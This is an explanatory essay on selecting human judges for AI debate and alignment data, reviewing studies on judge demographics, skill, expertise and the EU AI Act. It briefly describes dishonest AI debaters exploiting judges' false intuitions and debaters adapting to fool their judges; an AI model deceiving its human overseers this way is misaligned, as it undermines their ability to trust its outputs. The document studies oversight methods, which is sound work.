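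When compared with opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion than the other model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, following the public's rules about impartiality. The Americans who helped to write those rules apparently did not want a chatbot that shared their politics. A developer who judged the exercise by how closely the answers matched public opinion would count this as a failure, although the model may have been doing what the rule-writers asked.

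### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used a wider population. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

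Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it may seem, because participants never read the Model Spec. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document.

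OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which then went through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and set others aside. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes included new guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, lists politically tailored content and erotica as the proposals OpenAI didn't adopt.

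The public was therefore advising OpenAI, which kept the final decision. This arrangement is one answer to the worry about majorities, and it is defensible where the company can see dangers that participants could not. For example, reviewers considered whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale manipulation. But the arrangement lets OpenAI decide when the public is mistaken, and the company did not ask participants about the final amendments. OpenAI also admits that people judged each response in isolation, for instance erotica without considering children's safety. A debate could raise that concern before they decided, which is a practical reason to prefer people's views after argument to their first reactions.

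### Work in 2026

OpenAI researchers have since published more of what those participants wrote. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria for a good response. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, so, unlike an ordinary comparison, the data show how much people care as well as which side they take.

The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings for each request. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. They tested both versions on 140 of the requests with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. When two responses had different scores, people in both groups preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This is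 a modest sign that the criteria also reflect the preferences of people who didn't write them, although the new group was small.

One request in the dataset asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage between one man and several women, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without moral commentary, while others wanted it to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The scoring gave no extra weight to people who live in such marriages, so a broad international pool decided a question that arguably should be left to a much smaller group.

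*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* addresses a different weakness, the lack of variety in the options people choose between. Its dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. The paper found that models' usual responses are too alike to reveal the main ways in which values vary around the world, and that prompting a model for deliberately different responses helps greatly. Debate could have the same problem. If both debaters take positions that a typical American would find reasonable, a judge with other values can only pick the one she dislikes less, and her verdict will show little of what she thinks.

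## Do judges from different groups reach different verdicts?

After choosing a target population, a developer needs to know how much an unbalanced judge pool would matter. If people of every age, race and political outlook gave the same verdicts after a debate, she could recruit whoever was available. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that compared debate judges with opposing beliefs. Much larger studies have compared people who rated chatbot answers without hearing a debate.

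### Judges with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

Each judge read a claim (for example, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones) and recorded whether she thought it was true and how confident she was. She then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, asked it questions along the way, and gave a final answer. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, in which the experimenters assigned the adviser's side at random. Each session took about 11 minutes.

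The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of session, and debate's lead over consultancy at the end.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for the other group, are debate's leads over consultancy (last column) and are easy to mistake for these gains. The lead is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

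The paper is also inconsistent about whether the sceptics' 4.7-point difference is significant. In the text it is not (p = 0.2, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The text is probably right, because a simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.3.

The two groups did behave differently when they faced a lone adviser. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges were also slightly more likely to follow a consultant who corrected them (77.5% against 72.1%). Perhaps people who distrust official accounts are also slower to trust a single AI adviser. These subgroups contain between 40 and 76 sessions each, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real,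 mainstream judges deferred more readily than sceptics, and an opposing debater reduced the effect of that difference.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise performance across belief groups, but their experiment was too small to establish this. Their estimate for debate is compatible with a sizeable gap in either direction. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be right from about 61% to 79% of the time. The gap between the groups was also not significantly narrower under debate than under consultancy (p = 0.13).

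The debate judges were also filtered. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the experimenters then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then these 51 had more practice, but they knew little more about the claims, since their accuracy before a debate was only 1.8 points higher than the full group's before consultancy. However, they may have been unusually willing to follow an argument, which could have reduced the influence of their beliefs on their verdicts.

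Two groups of judges can be equally accurate and still reach different verdicts. If each group is right on 70% of true-or-false claims, they could agree on every claim, or on as few as 40% if their mistakes never overlap. A sceptic who rejects a true claim about vaccines and a mainstream judge who accepts an exaggerated one make the same number of mistakes, but the sceptic rewards a debater for casting unwarranted doubt, while the mainstream judge rewards one for overstating the evidence.

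Still, a seven-point gain among people who thought masks were useless is encouraging for debates about contested facts. We can infer less from it about questions of value, such as the teacher's dilemma, which have no correct answer that evidence could move both groups towards.

### Who thinks a conversation is unsafe?

Whether a chatbot's reply is safe is partly a value judgment. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something objectionable, and had 123 Americans each rate all 350 for safety. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is far too few to compare groups.

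The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, so the pool was balanced but did not match the American population. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These were 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women.

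A second set in DICES has 990 conversations and raters in India as well as the United States. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters after their own quality checks. In their opening example, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects generations of racist violence against Black Americans.

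A gap this large can reverse a verdict, because most of the Black raters would have called the reply unsafe and most of the White raters would not have. On a panel of only Black and White raters voting at these rates, a little over 40% would have to be Black for a majority to call the reply unsafe. A panel that matched a mostly White population would therefore reach the verdict of most White raters.

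Homan and colleagues chose that case as an illustration, and typical gaps are smaller. They estimated these gaps with a statistical model that accounted for some conversations being worse and some raters being stricter than others. Race alone made little clear difference. For men of average age and education, the estimated chance of an unsafe rating was below 12.5% in each of six racial groups. Gender alone probably had an effect, but there was only a 38% chance that the effect was large.

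Combinations of traits mattered more than single traits. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. A developer who balanced a pool by race and gender separately could miss both effects. But dividing raters by combinations of traits leaves small groups. The analysis had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together, and ten Indigenous raters.

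Age also seems to matter, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to the text, older raters gave fewer safe ratings, while according to a figure caption, unsafe ratings fall with age.

With only a term for each rater and one for each conversation, the model accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the batch of data raised this to 60.4%, and letting the effect of race vary with the other traits left it at 60.4%. This suggests that a developer who already knows how strict a person is learns little more from her demographic traits. Those traits may still matter, because each rater's own term already reflects anything about her background that makes her strict or lenient.

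In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. In 30% of the conversations, they chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so their strictness could reflect better knowledge of the risks, the company's policy or both.

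Tired or careless raters cause some of the disagreement in all such data, but probably not most of it. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two public sets of preference data in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error. Aroyo and colleagues are more cautious about their own data and say that separating sincere differences from noise needs further work.

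### When the choice of raters changes the preferred model

A difference in ratings matters to a developer if it changes which system she would build. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, and surveyed their backgrounds and values. Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots on subjects they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The recruits included samples of at least 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to resemble the census in age, gender and ethnicity.

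Kirk and colleagues used these two samples to simulate choosing a judge pool. They drew 100 people at random, found the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how much the rest of the population liked it. They repeated the draw many times, then tried groups of 10, 20 and 50, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that other people disliked. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to pick models that suited outsiders less well. In the American sample, for instance, a group of men produced worse results for the whole population than a mixed group of the same size.

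For race, groups of 100 White Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but they left non-White people worse off. This may be because more uniform groups vary less in their choices from one sample to the next, so they find the majority's favourite more reliably. If the difference is real, a developer who measured only average satisfaction would conclude that the all-White panel was better.

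The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's top choice when it appeared with three others picked at random. Random choice would give 25%, so people did share some preferences. But even a perfectly representative panel that had to choose one model would have chosen one that most people ranked below another.

The dataset also shows differences between regions, but these are harder to interpret. One of the 21 models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But the order of the top ten also varied between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences are probably noise.

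People in different groups also tended to raise different subjects. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. A model might therefore do badly with one group because of the questions that group asks. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using only participants with an equal number of conversations of each type, but the subjects within a type could still differ. This problem doesn't arise in a debate if all the judges receive the same questions.

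### Five countries, each divided within itself

The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* drew everyone's questions from the same set of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for travel advice. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in samples that matched the adult populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the requests and chose among four answers to each. Researchers at Meta had written or edited three of the answers to express different values. Two of these took opposite sides on one dimension, and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was an ordinary chatbot response.

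The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. If someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, a reply near the religious end of the first dimension might wish her strength from her faith, while one near the secular end might remind her that healing takes time.

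In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners, such as traditional and security-minded or secular and self-expressive. A developer couldn't have predicted a person's preferences from their nationality. Part of this spread is chance, since each person's position on one dimension depends on only about seven choices. But someone choosing at random would rarely end up far from the middle, even with only seven choices, so chance is unlikely to explain why so many people fell into the corners.

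The Meta researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, but only 41% of people's preferences were. PRISM's participants chose among ordinary model answers like these, so its figures probably understate how much groups differ. When the researchers used PRISM's answers to train models towards each of the four values, every standard method worked poorly.

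The *Community Alignment* dataset, which the same researchers published with the survey, uses more varied answers. At least ten people compared the answers to each of more than 2,500 requests, and the annotators in each country are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This makes it better suited than PRISM to studying disagreement over a single question.

### The ecological fallacy

Group differences like those in DICES can lead people into the ecological fallacy, which is to assume that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. In the lynching case, someone guessing each Black or White rater's verdict from race alone would guess "unsafe" for all the Black raters and the opposite for all the White ones. She would be right about 32 of the 48 people, or 67%. If she ignored race and guessed "unsafe" for everyone, she would be right about 25, or 52%. Knowing race therefore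 helps, but guesses based on it would still be wrong for a third of the people, even in a case that the researchers picked because the gap was so wide.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict individual ratings in general. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic, an average of about 22 per person.

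The researchers started with a language model that had a separate component for each person, trained on that person's ratings. They then added components shared by everyone in a demographic group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. They did this in turn for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. For comparison, they built versions in which they assigned people to groups at random.

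Using the real groups did not significantly improve the model's predictions compared with using random groups or no groups. On a score where 100 is perfect, predictions of women's ratings reached 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that ratings depend on much more than demographics, and mention attitudes, moral values and psychological traits as other likely influences.

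The experiment is good evidence that demographics add little once one knows how someone rates, since the model had more than a dozen of each person's own ratings to learn from. That is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A developer recruiting strangers doesn't have those ratings, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can help as a first guess. They also tested one trait at a time, whereas the DICES analysis found its clearest effects in combinations of traits, and they didn't test race, the trait with the widest gap in the lynching case.

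Subject matter probably makes a difference too. Orlikowski and colleagues used a broad mix of toxic comments, most of them not about the raters' own groups. They cite earlier research in which gay and transgender raters, among others, found attacks on their own group more toxic than other people did. They expect demographics to help more with such material. They also cite a study of four other language tasks that found no significant difference between men and women.

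People's own accounts are consistent with this. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts and explained which parts of their background had shaped each judgement. The parts they named changed with the text. This is weak evidence of what actually influenced their judgements, because the researchers told them to look for such influences. But if these accounts are right, no fixed list of traits would capture what matters on every question.

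### What matching by demographics can and can't fix

A developer doesn't need to predict each judge's verdict to get a representative panel, because quotas for age or race work through group averages. If her Black judges are a fair sample of the Black population, it doesn't matter that 30% of them disagree with the other 70%, because the people they represent are split the same way. The ecological fallacy is therefore a greater danger for small panels. A single Black judge would have a 30% chance of disagreeing with her group's majority on the lynching case. With five, the chance that most of them would disagree with it falls to about 16%. A panel of 12 with one member from each minority may look diverse, but it can't show how opinion is divided within each minority.

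Even in a large pool, quotas work only if the recruits in each group resemble the people in that group who weren't recruited. Suppose that younger and older people each make up half the population, and that 70% of younger people and 50% of older people favour answer A, so 60% of the public favour it. If 80% of the judges were young, 66% of the judges would favour A, and age quotas would correct this six-point error. Now suppose that people who sign up to judge AI debates are keen on technology, and that in both age groups they favour A by 15 points more than other people their age. Then 75% of a panel with perfect age quotas would favour A, which is still 15 points too high.

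Both problems are likely in practice. The participants in PRISM and the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and Kirk and colleagues warn that its workers may have different incentives from the wider public. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population, recruiting with quotas and recording details about the raters so that researchers can correct imbalances later. This is sensible, but the details should include more than demographics. A developer would probably learn more about a judge from a few questions about relevant beliefs and her verdicts on a few trial debates than from her age and education.

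Demographic matching can't establish that a panel shares the population's values, but it is still worth doing. It protects against a pool with hardly anyone from a group that sees a question differently, and the DICES and PRISM results show that underrepresenting such a group can change the outcome.

### Ratings without an argument

None of the raters in these datasets heard a case for and against the answer they were rating. The median DICES rater spent about two minutes on a conversation, while Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on a claim and could ask questions. Rater studies therefore measure something close to a first reaction. A developer can learn from them which subjects divide people, which combinations of traits to look out for and how many people she needs to detect group differences, but not whether a debate would narrow those differences.

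Debate might well narrow some of the gaps between groups. Perhaps some White raters passed the lynching exchange because they took it for nonsense and didn't think of its history. A debater who explained the reference might change their minds, so a gap that came from missing knowledge would shrink. Other raters may have understood the reference and thought a chatbot should be allowed to say tasteless things. More information wouldn't change their minds, and a debate could even deepen the disagreement by giving each side better reasons for what it already believed.

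Researchers could separate these possibilities by recording each judge's verdict before and after a debate on a question of value, and comparing how far each group moved. They would need many more judges than debate experiments usually have. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups on a single question, such as 60% against 50%, would take about 385 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Rahman and colleagues had 34 per group, although each judge gave verdicts on several claims.

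## Do skilled or expert judges decide more accurately?

A developer who worries about mistaken verdicts could choose judges for their ability as well as their background. Ability can mean knowledge of the subject, skill at weighing arguments, or care. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a patient needs surgery. One judge is a surgeon and already knows the answer. Another has no medical training but notices that one debater never answered the other's main objection. A third is skilled enough to notice the same gap but misses it because she didn't read the last round carefully.

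Knowledge is the least useful of the three when the debaters know more than any available judge. It also complicates experiments, because a judge who already knows the answer can be right whatever the debaters say. To account for this, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. Experiments with judge models have the same problem. *Confirmation bias* cites work by Engels and colleagues in which more capable models made better judges, but those models may have known more of the answers already.

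### Student debaters and screened annotators

The early experiments with human judges limited the role of prior knowledge by asking about stories the judges hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people at New York University took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, half of whom had debated competitively, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so prior knowledge had almost no influence.

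These judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. The judges came from the same small group throughout, so debate needed debaters who argued well, as well as good judges, to do better than consultancy.

The experimenters rewarded careful judging with a place on a leaderboard, though not with money. A judge's score for each session was

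log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended 90% sure of the right answer would score about −0.25. If she ended 90% sure of the wrong answer, she would score about −3.4. The rule therefore punished confident mistakes far more than extra reading. Judges also learned the correct answer after each debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Few people who rate AI outputs get feedback that good.

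*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used similar stories with judges from outside the research team. The experimenters recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform where annotators join by referral. After training and testing them, they kept 21, selecting people who agreed with other judges and explained their verdicts well. They didn't select for correct answers, because a developer using debate in practice would have no answer key.

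The 21 judges, who hadn't read the stories, were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy, while people with no help were right 60% of the time. The debate result is close to the 89% that readers with the full text scored in earlier research on a slightly harder set of questions. To measure how much the screening contributed, the experimenters would need to compare the 21 with the nine they rejected on the same debates. The 88% can't be compared directly with New York's 84%, because the debaters were different.

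### How much do judges differ?

Judges in the New York experiment seemed to vary in skill. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this was luck, because judges decided only about eight debates each on average, and someone with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get all eight right about a quarter of the time.

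The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates a judge's skill from chance. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of debates, and one the same distance below average in about 79%. This difference is useful if it is real, but much smaller than the gap between a perfect judge and a poor one. The estimates also come from a small group of judges, nearly all of them interested in argument, and members of the public might vary more in skill.

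*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* classified the causes of each wrong verdict, and many of those causes were carelessness by the judge. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25% she stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other, and in 8% she stopped immediately after changing her mind. In 17% she misread the question. A mistake could have several causes, and in 46% of the wrong verdicts the honest debater also failed to use important evidence.

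Some of these errors have simple remedies. The software could prevent judges from ending a debate after the first round, or require them to read one more round whenever they change sides. A developer could apply such rules to every judge without excluding anyone, so they should come before any skill filter. They wouldn't help as much with overconfidence or with the 29% of mistakes in which the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

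For future training, the researchers recommend skilled judges who are not subject experts, with practice at stating their confidence accurately and continuous feedback. They want to avoid experts because a judge who already knows the answer doesn't need the debate. Using non-experts is a sensible way to test the method and to collect verdicts that depend on the arguments, but the experiment did not compare experts with non-experts.

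### Law, surgery and an invented language

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* come closer to testing different kinds of ability, although neither was a full debate. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. An AI system answered 75% of them correctly, and the experimenters told participants that it was usually but not always right.

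The first study recruited 192 people through Prolific, each of whom answered four questions before and after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's 75%. Half also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate on questions the AI got wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

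Afterwards everyone took tests of reasoning. People who were better with numbers and probabilities did slightly better on the main task (a correlation of 0.25), as did those who were better at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises (0.15). Scores on the other two tests, a set of trick questions and a logic puzzle, were not significantly related to performance on the main task. Numeracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's scores, and even this link was not significant in the fuller analyses. The main task measured each person's accuracy with just four questions, which is very crude, so the true relationship could be stronger. These results suggest that the tests would make a weak filter for choosing judges, but they don't show that reasoning ability is irrelevant.

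The second study did more to encourage careful work. The experimenters hired 106 British freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task reliably. Each earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants saw the AI's answer before they began their research, and half also received its suggestions for checking that answer. The two halves were right 73% and 74% of the time.

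Paying participants more made no obvious difference to their accuracy. The later participants earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer and were right about 75% of the time, compared with about 73% for the earlier group. Their instructions had also changed, so this was not a clean test of payment. Although the participants were committed and had time, internet access and a reason to be right, they did no better than the AI they were checking. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Research doesn't help much if judges use it to find support for what they have already read.

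### Did professional experience help?

Some of the freelancers had professional experience or training in medicine or law, and a few had learned an invented language. None of these backgrounds significantly affected how much probability they gave to the correct answers.

This is weaker evidence against a benefit from expertise than it appears. The analysis tested whether people with medical experience did better across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban. A doctor might have had a large advantage on the surgical questions that barely showed in the average. The study as a whole also had few specialists. Sixteen people reported medical experience, ten reported legal experience and three had learned an invented language, and the first two groups could include students. To find out whether surgeons judge debates about surgery better than lawyers do, an experimenter would have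 to recruit enough of both and compare them on those debates alone.

Another part of the study suggests that the AI's answer may have hidden real differences in ability. Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing it. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the ten scores was 12 percentage points, compared with the roughly six that chance would have produced if all ten had been equally able. Among the people who saw the AI's answer, it was between four and six.

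The group had only ten people, and the experimenters did not assign them to it at random. But the pattern would make sense if people who all see the AI's answer tend to follow it, which would pull the accuracy of both the best and the worst judges towards the AI's own. A developer who wants to find good judges should therefore test them without showing them the AI's preferred answer.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the skill of their two best searchers by fine-tuning a language model on 72 records of the pair's research. They then had the model produce similar research for new questions, but it did no better than when they asked it for the answers directly. The skill may have been hard to capture in a record of web pages visited, or it may have depended on knowledge that the records didn't show.

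Experienced professionals can also judge poorly in their own field. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people who had run A/B tests for at least two years predicted the results of 50 such tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which works better. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and their most confident predictions were right 49.3% of the time. The researchers call the measurement exploratory, and it didn't include debates or a comparison with laypeople. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume a professional will be accurate, even one who has spent years on the kind of question being asked.

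### Knowledge that looks like skill

A judge's own knowledge can make an oversight method appear to work better than it does. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people without the chatbot or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team thought good questioning, such as asking the chatbot for its detailed reasoning, had contributed to this result.

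*Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person against 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8). If cross-examination were producing the gains, one would expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often. The researchers suggest that participants may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

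Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 65% alone. A chatbot is right on 70% of the questions, including 70% of the ones she doesn't know. If she answers what she knows and copies the chatbot otherwise, she scores 79%. She beats both the chatbot and her own unaided score without evaluating any arguments. If a later chatbot knows everything she knows, this method won't improve on the chatbot's score, however careful she is.

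The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive. People probably talk for longer about questions they find hard, and they are more likely to get those questions wrong, so the pattern could appear even if cross-examination helped. The same data showed no such pattern on reading-comprehension questions. The reanalysis also doesn't apply to the two debate experiments with science-fiction stories, because the judges had almost no relevant knowledge to contribute. For debate, it suggests that a panel of experts might do well in a trial because of what they know, and then do much worse when the debaters know more than they do.

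### Does judging skill last?

Irving and Askell's hope for superjudges depends on judging skill lasting, as superforecasters' skill did. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy, and the benefit was still there one or two years later. Irving and Askell distinguish this kind of ability from expertise and cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They thought skill at evaluating arguments might carry over from one subject to another, although expertise often doesn't.

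No study of debate judges seems to have shown that skill at judging lasts or transfers to other kinds of question. The New York experiment ran for about seven months, but it used one kind of question, and most judges decided too few debates to show whether the best ones stayed the best. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate, which keeps one debate from influencing the next but makes it impossible to tell a good judge from a lucky one. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* each answered questions on several subjects over several weeks, which is closer to what a test of lasting, transferable skill would need. But they were checking an answer they had already seen, and the probabilities they gave to the right answers varied about three times as much between questions as between people.

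A proper test would rank judges on one set of debates and see whether the ranking held on later debates about another subject. Distinguishing a judge who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time takes about 110 debates by the usual statistical standards. At 11 minutes per debate, as in the COVID-19 experiment, each judge would need about 20 hours for each subject.

The comparison with forecasting may also be too hopeful. A forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened, but a judge may never learn whether her verdict on a hard question was right. Debaters in training also adapt to their judges, unlike the events a forecaster predicts, so a judge who was hard to fool last month may be easier to fool after the debaters have practised against her. Superjudges would need to stay accurate as debaters improve, and a fixed set of debates wouldn't test whether they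 could.

### Professional fact-checkers and lay groups

Even if individual laypeople are less reliable than experts, a balanced group of them might do as well. The gain depends on how one pools their verdicts, but two studies of news stories give some idea of how such groups compare with professionals on contested facts.

*Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated the articles' accuracy from only the headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers matched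 one another.

This is a good result for people who hadn't read the articles, but if fact-checkers often disagree, a lay group can match them as well as they match each other and still differ from them on many stories. Laypeople who knew more about politics, reasoned more reflectively or preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers, so selecting laypeople for this agreement could also have changed the group's politics.

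Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories from ordinary people and had professional fact-checkers assess the same stories, all within 72 hours of publication. Machine learning models that combined the lay evaluations identified false stories better than simple rules such as a majority vote, but neither approach performed as well as the professionals. Both worked best when the researchers used only evaluations from people with high political knowledge.

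Timing probably explains part of the difference. In the first days after a story appears, there may be little other reporting for a layperson to remember or look up, while a professional knows how to check a claim at its source. The studies also chose their stories differently and set different standards. Matching the professionals' average ratings depends partly on ranking stories roughly by accuracy. Identifying false stories also requires deciding whether each one is false, and a group can rank stories fairly well but still be too lenient in making that decision.

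Both studies used professional fact-checkers as the standard of accuracy, so neither could have found that laypeople were more accurate. No one in either study heard opposing arguments. A debate might help a lay group by bringing out the source that a fact-checker would have found, if one debater had a reason to mention it. No published debate experiment appears to have tested this by giving the same debates to fact-checkers and balanced lay groups. Until one does, it seems safest to use people with relevant knowledge for new or technical claims, and to treat balanced lay groups as a plausible alternative for claims that have had time to attract scrutiny.

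### What European law asks of overseers

Official rules on human oversight mostly concern competence. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

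Article 14 also says overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The freelancers' experience suggests that awareness may not be enough. They knew the AI was sometimes wrong, and their research still made them more confident in its mistakes. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but two people with the same training could make the same mistake.

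Neither article requires overseers to resemble the population that a system affects, in traits or values. The duties apply to people who supervise a system in use, whereas a debate judge usually works earlier, while developers are training it. Article 10 of the Act does require the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. If a developer trained such a system on debate verdicts, those verdicts might count as training data, and the judges' representativeness could then matter legally.

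## Does selecting judges for skill change the values on the panel?

A rule that requires only competence, like the AI Act's rule for overseers, can change whose values a panel reflects, even if nobody intends it to.

### An invented example

In an invented example, graduates make up 35% of a population, and 40% of them favour answer A to a question of value. The other 65% are non-graduates, and 70% of them favour A. A developer who wants careful judges sets a reading test, which 65% of graduates and 15% of non-graduates pass.

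| | Share of population | Favour A | Pass the test | Share of judge pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
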